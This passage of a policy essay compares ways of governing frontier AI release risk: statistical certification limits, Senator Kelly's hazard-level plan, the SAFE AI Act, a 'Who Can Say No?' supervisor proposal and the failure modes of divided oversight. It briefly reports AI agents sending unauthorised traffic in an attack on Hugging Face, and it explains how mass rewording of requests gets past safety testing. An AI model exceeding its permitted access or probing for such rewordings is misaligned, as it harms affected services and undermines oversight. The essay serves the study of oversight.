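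This approach is attractive because the authority publishes the limit, δ, before anyone sees a result, so a developer can't move it to fit its model's result. Anyone with access to the system can also repeat the test.

The method works much better for frequent failures than for rare ones. Its margin for error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. If the average failure rate across *n* pictures is $\hat{p}$, then with 99% confidence the true rate *P* satisfies

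$$P \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}$$

Even if the test finds no failures at all, the margin alone must be no bigger than δ, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.3}{\delta^2}$$

A limit of one failure in 100 requires about 23,000 pictures. A limit of one in a billion requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. A sharper formula would reduce this to about 4.6 billion pictures. Using the bell curve is also a problem when failures are rare, because the tester has to extend it far beyond any score in the sample, and a small error in its shape can change the answer enormously. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so a tester could certify an unsafe system.

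Misuse is an even bigger problem. Suppose one in 10,000 rewordings of a request gets a model to help with a weapon. A random test would show a failure rate of 0.01%, but someone who automatically tries 50,000 rewordings should find about five that work. The method leaves out deliberate attacks and unforeseen inputs, and text given to language models often fails the bell-curve check. The method could still help with more common faults. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. But no such test can establish that a model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing mass deaths. Stage One could work without Stage Two, since an authority can publish a limit and let somebody else find a better way to measure risk.

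### Hazard levels and resident examiners

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, issued *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) on 17 November. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a plan. It isn't written as a bill, and Congress would have to enact it before any agency or company had to follow it.

Under the plan, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check the safeguards while a model is still in development. Kelly compares the examiners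 to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories.

Under this approach, developers would no longer decide which models are dangerous or how much protection is enough. But it would not set a maximum acceptable risk. Kelly bases it on biosafety levels, which specify the equipment and procedures a laboratory needs for a given germ but not how often an escape is tolerable. The tolerated risk is whatever remains once the safeguards are in place. That may be a sensible way to start when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well, and early nuclear regulators did much the same.

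The plan doesn't specify who can halt a release if an examiner finds that the safeguards fall short. Its civil liability applies only to defence contractors that hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs, so a company that did the same with a consumer product would face only ordinary law.

The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, deals with the first of these problems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would also put government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

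### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies lose control of AI by delegating one decision after another until nobody is in a position to refuse. They propose three measures.

Each important decision would have a named owner. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, how it answered the objections, and whether it could undo the decision. A public summary would name the owner but protect junior staff who had objected. If the decision turned out badly, reviewers would judge whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, so a careful decision would still be defensible.

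A supervisor working inside the company could stop a short list of actions, including starting very large training runs, releasing highly capable models and letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. A fund that all participating developers pay into would finance the position, and the chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor. Disagreements would go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

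The company would also publish how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team needed to check it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows why the checking time matters. Engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. If a company starts a new model every two months and needs three months to check each one, the unchecked work piles up. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat the ratio of the two times as a measure of safety, since a slow check can still be a bad one. They want each company to commit in advance to what it must finish checking before it takes the next step.

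For now, the proposal calls only for developers to publish names, times and rules, which they could do straight away. Giving the supervisor power to stop a release would require a contract, and later a law to bind companies that refused to sign. Three of the proposal's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose. More importantly, the proposal doesn't give anyone the job of deciding how much risk is too much. Instead, the owner would make that judgement for each release, and the supervisor would accept or reject it.

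### One release under four arrangements

Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing its new model will lead to mass casualties within a year, while an outside evaluator who has seen the same test results estimates 1 in 100.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Who can stop the release | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer's leadership | Only the developer | The company, if victims sue or it broke its own framework |
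| Agency licence | The agency | The agency, by withholding approval | Agency heads, to the president and Congress; the company, to victims |
| Court order | A judge, if the government brings a case | The judge | The company, to victims; officials, for whether they brought the case |
| *Who Can Say No?*, with a contract | The named owner, subject to the supervisor | The owner or the supervisor | The owner, by name, in a public review; the supervisor, for stopping it or failing to |

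Under self-regulation, the developer chooses which risk estimate to use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, includes a "systemic risk acceptance determination" among the company's own steps. The developer's leaders could rely on their own estimate, or accept the evaluator's and release the model anyway. The evaluator can object, and perhaps publish the objection. Officials might intervene, as they did with Anthropic's models in June, but no rule requires them to.

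Under a licensing system, a disagreement about risk puts the developer at a disadvantage, because the model stays off the market until officials approve it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a system. If an evaluator's risk estimate were ten times the developer's, the developer would have to explain why it was too high, and an agency that wasn't sure could wait. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill relies on independent organisations for testing, so officials might have to choose between the two estimates without having made their own.

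The court-order rule in Anthropic's draft bill has the opposite effect, since the developer can go ahead unless a judge stops it. The judge might accept the evaluator's estimate of 1 in 100 and still find that the danger isn't "imminent".

The contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would require the owner to record both estimates and answer the evaluator in writing. The supervisor could then impose a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend. A tenfold disagreement about the risk of mass casualties looks like a good reason to impose one. Without the contract, the release would go ahead as it does under self-regulation, except that the public would know who made the decision.

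In all four cases the dispute is over which estimate is right, and a limit on acceptable risk might have made it unnecessary. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regarded a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people as the limit of what is tolerable. The developer's own estimate is five times higher. The model would fail under that limit whichever estimate was correct, and the supervisor, agency or judge would have a much easier job.

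A developer that knew the limit was 1 in 5,000 might report a risk of 1 in 10,000 to stay below it. The dispute with the evaluator would then still decide the outcome. A public limit therefore needs an independent body to measure the risk, and this is the best argument for dividing the work among institutions.

### How a divided system can fail

Each body may do its own job properly and still leave a risk that nobody is responsible for. Suppose three agencies each handle one of Kelly's hazards, and each accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. A model that just passes all three has a combined risk of

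$$1 - 0.999^3 \approx 0.3\%$$

or about 1 in 330, which none of the agencies approved. Gaps can also open over time. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before a federal system works, neither will be protecting the public in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act and its two main rivals avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

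Extra checkers can also make everyone less careful. If two independent reviewers each catch 90% of dangerous models, only 1% get past both. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 60%, 16% get past both, compared with the 10% that one diligent reviewer would miss. After a disaster, the developer can point to its certificate, the tester to the official limit, and the authority to the tester. Naming one institution as responsible makes it harder to shift blame this way, but a supervisor may still fail to use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

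Passing a decision between bodies takes time, which delays the model's benefits if it is held back and exposes people to its risks if it is already on sale. Stopping a release before hearing the appeal therefore matters even more when several bodies are involved. Even then, evaluators may fall behind. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

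The most troubling failure is that whoever measures compliance can make an authority's strict limit meaningless, probably without the public noticing. *Bounding the Black Box* shows how this might happen. When the scores don't follow a bell curve, the tester may narrow ε until they do and certify the system only for that smaller range. The certificate is supposed to state what it leaves out, but customers are likely to remember only that the system passed. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's plan for federal testing, because the methods don't exist yet and the government would develop them with the companies it is supposed to measure.

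It helps if evaluators are independent of developers, though people disagree about what independence requires. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which holds that developers should not own their evaluators, give them other significant business or make any payment depend on the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues are stricter and don't want a developer to pay its own supervisor at all. Money isn't the only possible source of bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. If such an evaluator estimated a risk at 1 in 100 and the developer estimated it at 1 in 1,000, the developer might call the higher estimate ideological and the evaluator might call the lower one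 self-serving.

The authority that sets the limit should therefore also decide who measures the risk, what the tests must cover and which estimate counts when experts disagree. It could, for example, compare the highest credible estimate with the limit. This rule would sometimes keep a safe model off the market because one evaluator was too pessimistic, so the authority would also need a quick way to reject an estimate that the evaluator can't defend.
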